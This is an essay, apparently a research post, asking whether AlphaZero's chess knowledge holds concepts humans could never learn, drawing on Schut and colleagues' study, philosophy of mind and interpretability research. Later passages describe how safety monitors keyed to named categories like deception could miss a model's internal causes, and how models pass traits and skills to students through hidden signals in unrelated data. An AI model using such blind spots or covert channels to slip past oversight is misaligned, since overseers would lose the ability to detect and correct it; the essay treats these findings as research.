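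If players understood the programs' ideas, they should be able to explain them, but often they can't. *Article*, a chess forum post by towforce (2026), quotes a report in *MIT Technology Review* that even top Go players don't understand all of AI's moves. In the same report, Lee Sedol compares imitating the programs to copying from an answer key.

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo played three games against KataGo with a two-stone head start. He lost the first, and said afterwards that the third move had taken him completely by surprise and made everything he had prepared useless. He then won the other two, the last by 11.5 points after 221 moves, as 권 (2026) reports in *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*. No one can memorise a game of that length against an opponent that plays unexpected moves, so he must have understood a great deal about Go, though the result cannot show how much of it he learned from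 machines.

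## Whether the test excludes alien concepts by construction

A test that accepts a concept only if people learn it cannot confirm concepts that people are unable to learn. This looks like a serious flaw in a study of knowledge that people lack. How serious it is depends on why people lack the concept and on how far the flaw applies to the work of Schut and colleagues, who used human learning only as a final check.

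### Undiscovered, out of reach and alien

An undiscovered concept is one that people lack but could learn if shown it. In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, Cappelen and Dever (2024) imagine an AI system that searches medical, weather and traffic records to find out why people in a community are dying younger. It might point to a disease nobody had noticed. Doctors would have no name for it, but they could learn to recognise it from examples.

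A concept is out of practical reach if people could learn it only with far more time than they have, or with new language or tools. For example, the cause of the early deaths might cut across "disease", "violence" and every other category investigators use, so they would struggle even to work out what sort of thing to look for. They might identify it after years of work and with a new vocabulary.

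An alien concept, in the strict sense, is a distinction the machine uses that no human could learn, however it was taught. Cappelen and Dever come closest to this with a map-making system that is free to redesign its own maps. It might adopt a non-Euclidean geometry and merge spatial, temporal and political relations into one layout, until people could no longer recognise them as maps. But mathematicians routinely work with non-Euclidean geometry, so even these maps might be unlearnable only in practice.

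Published definitions often fail to distinguish concepts that people cannot understand from concepts that cannot be translated into language they already have. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) define "Alien Concepts" as machine concepts that are fundamentally incomprehensible to people, as opposed to those people could understand with effort, translation or good explanations. They also describe alien concepts as "effectively untranslatable", which is a weaker condition. Cappelen and Dever suggest that physicists before relativity may not have had the language to express the modern concept of mass, yet physics students learn it every year.

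In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) look for distinctions inside language models for which no adequate human concept is available. They say they mean something stronger than an idea people could grasp once they saw it. But a concept could be unavailable because people lack it now or because they could never have it, and the distinction would be strictly alien only in the second case.

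### The charge against the test

The argument that the test excludes alien concepts has four steps:

1. The test counts a concept as found only if people learn it.
2. People cannot learn alien concepts.
3. Therefore the test cannot find any alien concepts.
4. Therefore finding none is no evidence that none exist.

The second step is true by definition. The fourth follows from the third by Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change the odds of a hypothesis. Let A be the hypothesis that the machine uses alien concepts, and N the result that the test finds none. Then

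odds of A after the test = odds of A before the test × P(N if A is true) / P(N if A is false)

If the test cannot find alien concepts, N is certain whether or not A is true, so observing N does not change the odds of A.

Pierucci and colleagues make a similar criticism of interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. Researchers usually start from a human idea, such as deception, and search for it in the network. Even when they start without labels, they commonly judge the results by whether people can label them, so the findings are not an "unbiased census" of what the network represents.

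Networks could represent an enormous variety of distinctions, but researchers keep finding familiar ones. Pierucci and colleagues compare this to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why people have seen no sign of extraterrestrials in such a large universe. The lack of unfamiliar distinctions is less puzzling if the methods mostly look for familiar ones.

Language models learn from human writing, so much of what they represent should be familiar to us. AlphaZero learned chess without any human games, so there is less reason to expect its concepts to match ours.

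The third step needs a small correction, because a player might solve the puzzles with a familiar idea that roughly coincides with an alien one. Cappelen and Dever call this "bridging", where people use a concept of their own that is close enough to serve some of the same purposes. The test still cannot correctly identify an alien concept, but it might confirm one by mistake, recording it as a concept that people had learned.

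The first step is the most doubtful when applied to AlphaZero, because the researchers selected their concepts before any grandmaster saw them.

### Which concepts each choice favoured

Several of the researchers' choices narrowed the range of concepts they could find, but for different reasons.

| Choice | Mainly favours | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Linear vectors | Simple concepts | One direction cannot represent a concept that AlphaZero encodes in a more complicated form |
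| Sparse vectors | Simple concepts | The fitting procedure prefers vectors that use few neurons |
| One concept per plan | Simple concepts | A plan that depends on several interacting ideas may not yield a clean vector |
| A student with AlphaZero's architecture | Machine-learnable concepts | The student had to improve after training on examples |
| Stable puzzles | Simple concepts | AlphaZero had to judge the position reliably with a limited search |
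| Short teaching without words | Human-learnable concepts | The player had to get the idea from four examples in 15 to 20 minutes |

"Simple" here mostly means simple for AlphaZero to represent, which is different from being easy for people to understand. Pierucci and colleagues mention research showing that language models represent the days of the week in a circle. A method that looks for a single direction would not capture that circle, even though the concept is familiar. A single direction could also track something that nobody could understand. The restriction to linear vectors could therefore exclude familiar concepts as well as alien ones.

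Sparsity is a little more suspect. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that methods of this kind assume a theory of how networks store concepts, and that researchers sometimes choose such assumptions to make the results easier for people to understand. Schut and colleagues instead chose sparsity to keep their concepts minimal, but a vector with fewer parts may still be easier for a person to understand.

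An idea whose value becomes clear only after a very deep search would probably have failed the stability requirement. However, Schut and colleagues did not require AlphaZero's move to be much better than the alternatives, because that would have removed interesting strategic puzzles and left mostly tactical ones.

Two other choices made the test more likely to include alien concepts. One was to start from positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed, which favours ideas that are hard even for AlphaZero to learn. The other was to score concepts for novelty, since an alien concept could easily score high.

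### Why the student network could learn an alien concept

The student network had the same neurons and connections as its teacher and differed only in their settings. The finished AlphaZero is this same network with settings that encode every concept AlphaZero has, including any alien ones, so the student's design would not prevent it from learning a concept that no human could learn.

Schut and colleagues also required each student to learn quickly. They allowed only five passes through the training examples, because they had many concepts to test and found that five passes were enough to indicate how longer training would go. Concepts that a network learns quickly may also tend to be easier for people, in which case the student test would have made human-learnable concepts more common among those that passed.

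A concept that is easy for a network to learn can be very hard for a person. Suppose AlphaZero judges a certain kind of plan by adding up weights for the occupied squares, with a different weight for each of the 64 squares, such as 0.37 for one and −1.12 for another. Networks are built out of weighted sums, so the student network might learn this from a modest number of examples. A grandmaster would be very unlikely to infer the weights from four puzzles. A person could still apply the concept with a list of the weights and a calculator, so it is out of reach only in practice, but it shows that the student's success does not guarantee that a human would succeed.

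The working definition of a concept allows for concepts that people cannot learn, since the learner can be another AI agent. Schut and colleagues also did not try to screen for concepts that people could learn, and they thought doing so would be difficult "without inserting human bias".

The preprint reports that the grandmasters did not improve on five of the 13 concepts, and it describes one of these five concepts under the heading of unsuccessful learning. If the grandmasters had been the filter, all five would have been discarded.

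This is better than common practice in interpretability. Sparse autoencoders are a popular tool that breaks a network's activity into many separate features. According to *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), published results on them tend to showcase the features that make most sense to people, without making clear what proportion of the others do not.

The charge that the test excludes alien concepts therefore applies much more to what Schut and colleagues could confirm than to what they selected. An alien concept could have passed every filter and been turned into puzzles, and the grandmasters would then have failed to learn it. This defence has one possible gap, because the 13 concepts were only about a tenth of those that survived filtering. If the researchers picked the ones whose puzzles made most sense to them, human understanding would have influenced the selection.

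### A thousand candidates

A made-up example shows how misleading it would be to look only at the concepts that people learn. Suppose researchers extract 1,000 candidate concepts from a machine, and people could learn half of them. The test with human learners is imperfect. It passes 60% of the learnable concepts and, through luck or priming, 5% of the rest. The results are:

- 500 × 0.60 = 300 learnable concepts that pass
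- 500 × 0.05 = 25 other concepts that pass

People can learn only half of the candidate concepts, but they can learn 300 of the 325 that pass, or about 92%. Anyone who examined only the concepts that pass would wrongly conclude that people can learn nearly everything the machine knows.

The machine's concepts as a whole could be far stranger than the candidates. Suppose the machine uses 100,000 concepts and people could learn only 1% of them. If the extraction method mostly finds simple concepts, which are more often learnable, half of the 1,000 candidates might still be learnable. Again, 92% of the concepts that pass would be learnable, even though people could never learn the other 99% of the machine's concepts.

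The number of concepts that fail is more informative. The table repeats the calculation for different mixtures of candidates.

| Learnable candidates | Candidates that pass | Learnable share of those that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 100 of 1,000 | 105 | 57% |
| 500 of 1,000 | 325 | 92% |
| 900 of 1,000 | 545 | 99% |

When most candidates are learnable, many more of them pass. A researcher who knows the test's error rates can work backwards from the pass rate to f, the share of candidates that people can learn:

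f = (pass rate − 0.05) / (0.60 − 0.05)

With 325 passes out of 1,000, f is 0.275/0.55, or one half, which is the correct value. So a test that confirms only learnable concepts can still provide evidence about unlearnable ones, if the researchers report how many concepts they tested. The test cannot show how many of the unlearnable concepts are alien, because concepts can be unlearnable in practice for more ordinary reasons.

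The same calculation can be done for the grandmasters. On the earlier assumption that learning doubles a player's success rate to 50%, scores would improve for about 66% of learned concepts and 34% of the others. Scores improved for eight of 13 concepts, or 62%, so the estimated share learned is (0.62 − 0.34)/(0.66 − 0.34), or about 87%. But with 13 concepts, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 5% to 100%, even assuming that priming had no effect on the scores. The study reported the right kind of information, but far too little of it to estimate how many of the selected concepts people could learn.

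### Why the researchers wanted learnable concepts

Schut and colleagues were looking for knowledge worth teaching. In the preprint, they describe their ultimate goal as a world where human ability does not "come second" to AI. A concept that nobody could learn would not help achieve that goal, however important it was to AlphaZero's play.

The researchers also claim that teachable machine knowledge exists, which is much more modest than claiming to know how common it is. A geologist who drills only in promising places and strikes gold has shown that there is gold in the country, but not how much. Similarly, one new concept that a grandmaster had learned would be enough to support the researchers' main hypothesis. They state that they found "a subset of all possible concepts", and give their use of linear, sparse vectors as one reason.

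Another defence of the test is that the researchers needed some way to rule out meaningless vectors. A person might find an alien concept and a meaningless vector equally baffling, so without a test of usefulness, the researchers could have presented noise as evidence of a mind beyond our own.

However, the student network already provided such a test. The need to exclude noise therefore justifies using that network, but does not by itself justify requiring a human to learn the concept. The better reason to involve grandmasters is that the researchers wanted to help people play better chess, and only people could show whether the method did that.

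So the design suits its purpose. It becomes a problem only if someone uses the results to argue that AlphaZero has no concepts beyond human understanding.

### "Ultimately not beyond human grasp"

The preprint's abstract comes close to making that argument. It states that AlphaZero may have knowledge beyond what people know, but that this knowledge is "ultimately not beyond human grasp".

On a narrow reading, the claim covers only the concepts that the grandmasters learned. The word "ultimately" is then harmless, because anything a person can learn in an hour is within human grasp. The claim is as strong as the evidence that the players learned those concepts, and that evidence is suggestive but weak.

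On a broad reading, the claim covers whatever AlphaZero knows and people do not. The experiment could not have supported a claim that broad, even if it had gone perfectly. Suppose the grandmasters had clearly learned all 13 concepts, and that these were a random sample of the ones that survived the filters. If a fifth of the survivors were unlearnable, a sample of 13 would still have about a 5% chance of containing only learnable ones, so an unlearnable minority of that size would be hard to rule out. The result would also be very weak evidence about concepts that the linear vectors missed or the filters removed.

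The broad reading also conflicts with the preprint's appendix, where Schut and colleagues write that some concepts may be "intrinsically hard to understand and learn" for human players. They suggest that people and AlphaZero may differ in abstract thinking, general abilities and how much they can calculate.

In the abstract of the 2025 paper, the researchers describe a method that finds "novel yet teachable concepts" and leave out the phrase about human grasp. This wording is more accurate because it shows that they were looking for teachable concepts from the start.

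### What a failure to learn means

Any alien concepts that did reach the grandmasters would be among the failures, but so would many ordinary concepts. In the example with 1,000 candidates, 675 fail, and 200 of those are concepts that people could learn.

The problem also arises outside chess. *Interpreto* (2025), which describes a software library for explaining language models, lists it among the field's limitations. When a concept makes no sense to people, the cause may be a bad model, a bad set of concepts or a bad interpretation, and researchers cannot tell which.

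For example, the grandmaster probably did not learn the concept of playing for space while behind in material. This failure has at least four possible explanations.

The simplest is chance, since even a player who had learned a concept would often fail to improve on so few puzzles.

The teaching may also have been inadequate, though adding explanations would not necessarily have helped. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025, not Muggleton's 2018 paper of almost the same name) tried to teach people a strategy for choosing the most informative examples to learn from. Participants trained on electrical circuits and then faced two other kinds of problem with a similar structure. Some taught themselves, while others received either machine-generated explanations or short ones by experts. The machine-generated explanations were not good enough to teach the strategy, even though it clearly wasn't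 alien, since experts could write it down.

The problem may have been the concept vector. It might have mixed two ideas, so the Phase 1 puzzles illustrated one and the Phase 3 puzzles the other. The student network could still have learned from such a mixture.

Finally, the concept may have been beyond the player. There is slight evidence against this, since Schut and colleagues could describe the concept roughly in words and found that it was linked positively to rook activity and negatively to king safety. But a rough description may leave out the part that people cannot grasp. The links are also weak evidence, because the analysis linked 180,609 of 625,681 possible pairs of concepts, or 29%.

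More puzzles would make chance a less plausible explanation, and a second player, a better teacher or a month of practice would help rule out some of the others. If a player then succeeded, that would prove the concept is not alien. If every attempt failed, it would become more plausible that the concept is alien, but the failures could never prove it, because a strictly alien concept is one that cannot be taught by any possible method, including those nobody has invented yet.

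## Whether any concept could be beyond human learning

No experiment could prove that a concept is beyond human learning, but a philosophical argument might show that such concepts are impossible. If a pattern that people could never express or understand would not count as a concept, then failing to detect such a pattern would not be a flaw in a test.

### Davidson's argument from translation

A conceptual scheme is a system of categories through which a person or a culture makes sense of the world. Some philosophers have thought that two schemes could differ so much that beliefs in one have no counterparts in the other. Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argued that we cannot make sense of a scheme wholly untranslatable into our own. His argument goes roughly like this:

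1. Schemes go with languages, so a wholly alien scheme would be a language we could not translate at all.
2. To recognise it as a language anyway, we would need some other sign that it was one. The usual proposals are that a language organises the world (or our experience of it), or that it fits the world.
3. Organising requires separate things to organise. A person can tidy the shoes and shirts in a closet, but not the closet itself. A language that organised the same things as ours would have to be very like ours.
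4. A theory that fits all the possible evidence is simply true. An alien scheme would therefore have to be "largely true but not translatable".
5. We do not understand what it is for sentences in a language to be true independently of translating them.
6. So we have no idea what a wholly alien scheme would be.

The fifth step relies on the logician Alfred Tarski, who required a theory of truth for a language to imply, for every sentence s in that language,

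s is true if and only if p

where p is a translation of s into the language of the theory. For example, "Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white. Davidson thought that this was our best account of truth, and it makes essential use of translation.

He also considered conceptual schemes that differ only in part. Suppose a ketch sails by and your companion calls it a "yawl". They may have mistaken one kind of boat for the other, or they may use the word differently. To interpret them, you have to assume they are right about most things, and there is no general principle for deciding whether a remaining difference is one of belief or of concept.

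If this argument applied to machines, being learnable would be part of what makes something a concept, so no concept could fail a test of learnability. Schut and colleagues allow the learner to be another AI agent, but a strict follower of Davidson would count what one network teaches another as a concept only if people could express it too. On that view, the grandmasters could not have encountered an inexpressible concept, however badly they did.

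But the argument does not rule out alien concepts in chess. Davidson accepts that one language may have words with no match in another, and that we can make sense of such gaps if they are "local enough". AlphaZero and its human opponents share the board, the pieces, the rules and the aim of checkmate, so an unlearnable way of distinguishing between positions would be a local gap.

We can also judge success at chess without translating anything. Davidson imagines that we can translate Saturnian and that Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but that we cannot translate Plutonian ourselves. He asks how we would know that the Saturnians were really translating. In the AlphaZero study, we can answer the similar question of whether the student network really learned from AlphaZero, its teacher. The student began to find AlphaZero's moves in positions it had not trained on, so it had learned something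 useful, whether or not anyone could say what.

People may be able to learn a concept that cannot be translated, as they did with the modern concept of mass. *Schemes and Rudiments* makes the related objection that Davidson's principle is incompatible with explanations of how people learn languages and how languages evolve.

*In defence of a Dogma* (2004) argues that Donald Davidson equivocates when he moves from the claim that no language is untranslatable to the claim that there are no alternative conceptual schemes.

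### Nagel's nine-year-olds

The philosopher Thomas Nagel replied to Davidson in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) by imagining people who have the mental age of a nine-year-old all their lives. A great deal of mathematics and physics would always be beyond their understanding.

Suppose everyone were like this. One of them might wonder whether some truths were beyond them all, and another might answer with Davidson's argument that the idea makes no sense. The second person would be wrong. We could make the same mistake by accepting the argument, since some more capable being might understand truths that are beyond us, just as we understand truths that are beyond them.

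Edward (2009), in *Nagel on Conceivability*, finds this reply incomplete. Nagel explains why it is natural to believe in truths beyond our understanding, but he never addresses the appeal to Tarski, which is Davidson's reason for denying that there could be untranslatable truths. The complaint is fair, but an argument that would lead the nine-year-olds to a false conclusion must go wrong somewhere, even if Nagel hasn't shown where.

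In Edward's own example, a child who knows the rules of chess watches a game in which one player resigns. The players explain that the winner could have forced checkmate in four moves and demonstrate it on the board, but the child cannot follow. Further tests show that the child will only ever understand such explanations in fairly simple positions. The child doesn't lack any concept, since the explanation uses only familiar ones such as kings and moves.

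A truth could therefore be translatable into our language but still beyond what we can understand, so Davidson's view of translation and Nagel's view of human limits could both be right.

This possibility fits AlphaZero well. Anyone can write down its plans in ordinary chess notation, so they are translatable in one sense. But the reason a plan works might involve more variations than a person could ever keep in mind.

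### Minds with built-in limits

Jerry Fodor and Colin McGinn went further than Nagel and argued that we should expect to have such limits. Fodor (1983), in *The Modularity of Mind*, used the term "epistemically bounded" for a mind whose structure significantly restricts the beliefs it can entertain. He thought any mind whose nature limits the concepts it can form would be bounded in this way, since there would be thoughts it was not equipped to think.

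McGinn, in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), calls a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp that property. Monkeys, for example, are presumably closed to the property of being an electron. Electrons still exist, so a property can be real even if a certain kind of mind can never conceive of it.

McGinn also describes a mind that can form ideas only by copying what it perceives, as the philosopher David Hume thought human minds did. It could watch water boil but never form the idea of an atom, so it could not understand why water boils. It might still realise that there was something to explain. Similarly, a grandmaster might see that AlphaZero's move works but be permanently unable to form the idea that explains it.

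Human minds almost certainly have some limits, since every other animal's mind does. But we can infer very little from this about where ours are. McGinn argues that we can't understand how the brain produces consciousness, but he admits that a long history of failure to explain it is "scarcely conclusive". He also mentions that John Locke thought the true nature of matter was forever beyond us, which now looks wrong.

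McGinn compares us to five-year-olds trying to understand relativity, but some five-year-olds grow up to understand it. Nagel's example avoids this problem by making the limit permanent.

*Epistemic boundedness* (1993) adds limits of syntax, abduction (reasoning to the best explanation) and implementation to the limit of missing concepts, and discusses how an individual's limits differ from a society's. The child in Edward's example seems to have a limit of implementation, perhaps too little working memory. Writing, diagrams and other people can help with a shortage of working memory.

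In *Too hard for our kind of mind*, in the London Review of Books, Fodor describes McGinn's view that we are either not smart enough to solve the problem of consciousness or "smart in the wrong way", and suggests that these may be the same thing. They are very different for a teacher, because a notebook and an extra year might help a student who can't remember enough steps, but not one who could never form the necessary idea.

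### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch argues that people could form any concept. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he calls humans "universal explainers", meaning that we can in principle create and understand any explanation that anyone can.

Part of Deutsch's case comes from the theory of computation. A universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run, if it has enough memory and time. People can follow a program's instructions with pencil and paper, so they can carry out any computation too. If a superior being's thinking is also a kind of computation, its only advantages over us are speed and memory, and we can add to ours with machines. He thinks that anyone who insists there is a further gap we could never close is claiming that part of the world is inexplicable.

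If he is right, no concept is alien in the strict sense, and any concept that people cannot learn is beyond them only in practice. That would settle a philosophical question, but we would still know little about what a real grandmaster could learn.

The main body of AlphaZero's network performs about 1.4 billion multiplications to assess one position. A person doing one multiplication a second without stopping would need about 45 years to do the same, and roughly 450,000 years to reproduce a search of 10,000 simulations.

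A person who worked through AlphaZero's computation step by step would have its move but might not understand it. Deutsch would agree that following instructions is different from understanding, and would say that people could go on to find an explanation. But universal computation alone does not show that they could, because it guarantees only that people can reproduce what another mind does.

The dispute with Nagel also depends on who counts as human. Edward points out that for Nagel, a person whose mental faculties improved dramatically would no longer be "one of us". Deutsch has no such restriction. Suppose a grandmaster could learn one of AlphaZero's concepts only with a brain implant that multiplied their memory by a thousand. Deutsch could still call this a human learning the concept, but Nagel could take the need for an implant as proof that humans can't learn it.

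### Knowledge that need not suit people

The philosopher Paul Humphreys doubted that a theory of knowledge should still take human abilities as its standard, because scientists already rely on computations that nobody can follow. Ratti (2026) reconstructs his position in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* to argue against its pessimism.

Humphreys suggested that there may be "machine knowledge", based on representations that a computer builds for itself and that people may be unable to interpret. He called a process essentially opaque to someone at a given time if that person, by nature, cannot know all the elements of the process that matter to what it can establish.

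By this definition, AlphaZero's calculations are surely opaque to every grandmaster. But a person can learn a concept without knowing every step of the process that uses it. Chess players understand what a fork is (an attack on two pieces at once) without knowing how their own brains spot one. A concept is therefore not unlearnable just because the whole process is opaque.

Ratti replies that scientists can keep control over other important parts of a machine learning system even when its representations are opaque. He distinguishes checking that a system's results meet the standards of a field from tracing how it produced them. Checking results is unusually easy in chess because anyone can see who won.

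In many sciences, a machine's results are much harder to check. Ratti mentions that a network may classify medical images as showing cancer from information in them that has nothing to do with medicine. A pattern that people cannot interpret may be a mistake of this kind, so we should not assume that it is knowledge people cannot learn.

### Counting the possible distinctions

Pierucci and colleagues give a mathematical reason to think that networks could use distinctions outside human concepts. They compare the number of ways to divide up a network's internal states with the number of possible descriptions.

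A state is a complete set of activations at some point in the network, and a property is any set of states. Suppose a network has only ten neurons, each either on or off. It has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible states. Each state can be inside or outside a given property, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ properties, or about 10³⁰⁸. An alphabet of 30 characters allows fewer than 10¹⁴⁸ descriptions of up to 100 characters, so almost none of the properties can have a description that short.

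If the activations can take any value on a continuous scale, the number of states is infinite, and some properties have no finite description at all. To see why, put all the finite descriptions in a list, d₁, d₂, d₃ and so on, and choose a different state for each one, z₁, z₂, z₃ and so on. Now define a property D:

zₙ has D if and only if dₙ does not apply to zₙ

D cannot be the property that d₁ describes, because only one of the two applies to z₁. The same reasoning with z₂ rules out the property that d₂ describes, and so on for every description on the list. This is a version of Georg Cantor's proof that a set always has more subsets than members.

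The mathematics is sound, but it concerns possible properties, most of which are arbitrary collections of states that would be useless to any network. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge this. They hold that a structure in a network represents something only if it reliably tracks some regularity and plays a part in the network's computation. They accept that whether trained networks represent anything outside human concepts is an empirical question.

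A real network is a finite description. AlphaZero's settings would fit in about 100 megabytes, and together with the program that runs them they specify every distinction the network makes. So every distinction AlphaZero uses has a finite description. Pierucci and colleagues recognise that real networks have only finitely many states, and that the issue then becomes how long a description has to be.

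The length of a concept's description is a much better reason to doubt that people could learn it. Nobody could learn a concept from 100 megabytes of numbers. But counting the possible distinctions doesn't show that any of AlphaZero's concepts needs such a long description, because it doesn't show which distinctions training selects. The same counting applies to the states of a human brain, and we wouldn't conclude from it that people use concepts they could never describe.

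People can also learn some concepts without a description. A grandmaster might learn to recognise one of AlphaZero's concepts from examples, even if nobody ever managed to describe it.

Pierucci and colleagues imagine a feature in a language model that responds to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule, and a late branch that changes the result of a computer program. "Expectation violation" would only roughly describe what these have in common. But a person who saw enough examples might learn to predict which new cases would activate the feature, in which case the concept would be unfamiliar but not alien.

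### Perfect play without reasons

Endgame tables are a useful test of these ideas because they play perfectly and we know how they do it. To build one, a program starts from every checkmate with a given set of pieces. It works backwards to the positions where a player can deliver one of those mates, then to the positions where every move by the opponent leads to one of those, and so on. The finished table lists the result of every position and the number of moves needed to reach it, but contains no plans or principles.

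In 1978 the American grandmaster Walter Browne tried to win with a queen against a rook. His opponent, the program Belle, defended with a complete table for this ending. A player can claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, so Browne had 50 moves to win the rook or give checkmate. DavidMMIX's *Browne v Belle* records that Browne conceded a draw after 45 moves in the first game. He prepared better for a rematch and won the rook on move 50, according to *Mark Rubery Chess*.

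With perfect play, the queen never needs more than 31 moves to win the rook, so Browne was still far from perfect. But he had improved enough to win, and other players found an idea in how he won. DavidMMIX points out that the last 16 moves repeatedly use zugzwang, a situation in which a player would be fine if they did not have to move. Rubery mentions that the grandmaster John Nunn calls one way of placing the rook the "third-rank defence". Belle's table contained neither idea, and people formed both concepts themselves to make sense of play that had come from a list.

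The ending with two bishops against a knight is harder. Players had long believed that the side with the knight could draw by getting it to a safe square near a corner. In 1983 Ken Thompson, one of Belle's creators, computed a table showing that the bishops nearly always win, though it can take 66 moves.

Donald Michie, who proposed the three criteria for machine learning, was interested in whether a person could learn to do this. John Roycroft, a British expert on endgames, studied the ending with the table's help and described the attempt in *Expert against Oracle* (1988). He did not fully master it, which suggests that the ending is hard to learn from a table, but one person's difficulty is very weak evidence that nobody could learn it.

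With seven pieces on the board, the wins can be far longer. In 2006 Marc Bourzutschky and Yakov Konoval found a position in which the stronger side needs 517 moves to reach a simpler winning ending. The complete seven-piece tables later included a forced checkmate in 549 moves. The Dutch chess writer Tim Krabbé had already said that a grandmaster understands the moves in shorter, six-piece wins no better than a beginner does.

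The table identifies these wins without using any concept, so it contains no alien concept that a person could fail to learn. There may be a principle behind the moves that nobody has noticed. Or the moves may be correct only because every alternative takes longer or fails to win, for a different reason in each case.

In one sense, people already understand perfect play in these endings completely. The rules of chess and the method of working backwards from checkmate fit on a few pages, and they determine every entry in the table. But people lack a shortcut, a rule quick enough to use at the board. Concepts are valuable to chess players largely because they provide such shortcuts. If an ending has no shortcut, even an ideal student with the best possible teacher would have only the table to learn.

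Search can also produce correct moves without the relevant concept. ChessBase's *Computer chess history* describes a game in which the program CHESS 4.8 had a pawn against a queen. Human experts know that the position is a draw because the defender can let the pawn be captured when that leaves the king in stalemate. The program lacked this concept and evaluated the position as lost, but it defended perfectly by searching for ways to avoid losing the pawn.

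AlphaZero plays well in positions it has never seen, and its 100 megabytes could store answers for only a tiny fraction of all chess positions, so its network must have learned regularities of some kind. But AlphaZero also searches, and some of its best moves may depend on details of a particular position that no general idea would capture. If a grandmaster fails to learn from such a move, there may have been no concept behind it.

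## Testing for machine concepts without relying on a human learner

To tell whether a concept lies behind a machine's choices, researchers need evidence that doesn't depend on anyone understanding the concept. They can look for this evidence inside the network, in what another machine can learn from the network, or in separately trained networks. They can also name the concept and test whether the name works.

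### Locating a concept before knowing what it means

Pierucci and colleagues separate finding a structure inside a network from saying what it means, two tasks that interpretability researchers usually try to do in one step. By their definition, researchers have identified a representation when they can locate it, reproduce its pattern of activity and change it with consistent effects. They have interpreted it when they can say in human terms what distinction it encodes. In 1967 astronomers identified the first known pulsar without being able to interpret it. They measured its position and period before anyone knew that it was a spinning neutron star.

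Similarly, anyone who has AlphaZero's network and one of its concept vectors can calculate exactly how a chess position scores on that vector, but the descriptions of the vectors in words are vague.

Pierucci and colleagues propose three signs of a representation with no adequate human counterpart:

- Researchers find the same structure repeatedly across a defined set of inputs.
- Changing the structure changes what the network computes or does.
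- Human descriptions of the structure stay weak or unstable, although the structure itself is stable.

Finding a structure repeatedly rules out one-off accidents, but artefacts can recur too. For example, a search for exposed kings could find queens every time if the two usually appear together. The test can also miss a real concept that rarely applies to the chosen inputs.

A structure can also be stable without mattering. Pierucci and colleagues mention experiments by Menon and colleagues in which some features matched familiar properties of the input but had little effect on the network's computation. This is why they want researchers to intervene. Let Z be the activity of the structure and Y a measured outcome, such as whether AlphaZero attacks the king. The structure has an effect if

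P(Y | do(Z = z + δ)) ≠ P(Y | do(Z = z))

where "do" means that the researchers set the activity themselves instead of waiting for it to occur, and δ is the size of the change. A large enough push in any direction will disrupt a network, so they also need to push equally hard in random directions for comparison.

Researchers should choose candidates using one set of data and test them on another. A team that tested 1,000 meaningless directions against 20 outcomes, with the usual 5% threshold, would find about 1,000 effects by chance. Even on new data, an artefact would still pass the test if the network relied on it. The test would also reject a real concept if the network stored the same information elsewhere and its behaviour didn't change.

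The test still depends on people because it requires descriptions of the structure to stay weak, so someone has to try to describe it and fail. A vector that mixed two familiar ideas would pass, since different people would describe different parts of the mixture, while an alien concept would fail if everyone agreed on a plausible but wrong label. A failure to describe a structure is therefore as ambiguous as a grandmaster's failure to learn a concept.

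Pierucci and colleagues propose a programme but report no confirmed case, and their examples are hypothetical. One, the "echoid", would make distant words in a text more likely to share some feature of spelling. They concede that people could describe it completely, so it would be strange but not alien. Another, the "latent attractor", would draw the network towards the same internal region after apparently unrelated inputs, for no reason anyone could identify.

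Pierucci and colleagues' main practical reason for searching for machine concepts is safety. Monitors and evaluations test for categories that people can name, such as deception and power seeking. If a model's actions depend on an internal distinction outside those categories, a monitor might label the behaviour correctly and still miss its cause. The group therefore wants researchers to be able to track and constrain such distinctions before they understand them. The argument holds even if no machine concepts are strictly alien, since a distinction that people could learn but have not yet named would cause the same problem.

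### Teaching a closely related machine

The AlphaZero study used a machine learner, but the student network was an earlier version of its teacher, so the two shared an architecture, starting weights and part of their training. Experiments with language models show that a student this similar to its teacher can learn things from it that hardly count as concepts.

In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le, Chua and colleagues (2026) gave a teacher model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it generate sequences of numbers. A student model trained on the sequences also came to prefer owls, even though they contained no references to owls.

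The preference seems to pass largely through accidental connections between animals and numbers, which the student can pick up because it has the same ones. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) tested whether the numbers carry some meaning instead. For example, a model that prefers cats might produce more nines because people say that cats have nine lives. Hadley and Gultepe reasoned that random noise in the model's weights should weaken such a link, so they added noise and used the same noisy model as both teacher and student. The effect instead became 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times as strong in another.

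Skills can also pass between models in this way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher model that counted letters with 97.6% accuracy wrote answers to 11,000 unrelated instructions. After training on those answers, a student built on the same base model improved at letter counting by 16.8 percentage points, while a control student did not improve. A student built on a different base model scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control.

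So a student may improve at something its lessons do not contain. Schut and colleagues partly guard against this with a control student trained on random positions, which also learned from AlphaZero's preferences but improved less on the concept. They note that even prototypes chosen with a random vector are informative, since they come with AlphaZero's chosen moves. The student taught the concept also had relevant examples to learn from, so it had less need of hidden signals.

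The test scored students by how often they agreed with AlphaZero, so it could reward copying AlphaZero's arbitrary choices. If AlphaZero consistently chooses one of two equally good moves, a student that learns to do the same will score higher without playing better chess. The test could also reject a real concept that was too hard for a weak student to learn in a few passes through the examples.

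### Teaching a machine of a different design

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) measured how much hidden transfer remains when teacher and student differ. The students trained on numbers from a teacher with a favourite animal. The paper counted the runs in which a student gave that animal a higher probability than any control student did. The first four rows are for small models from the Pythia family.

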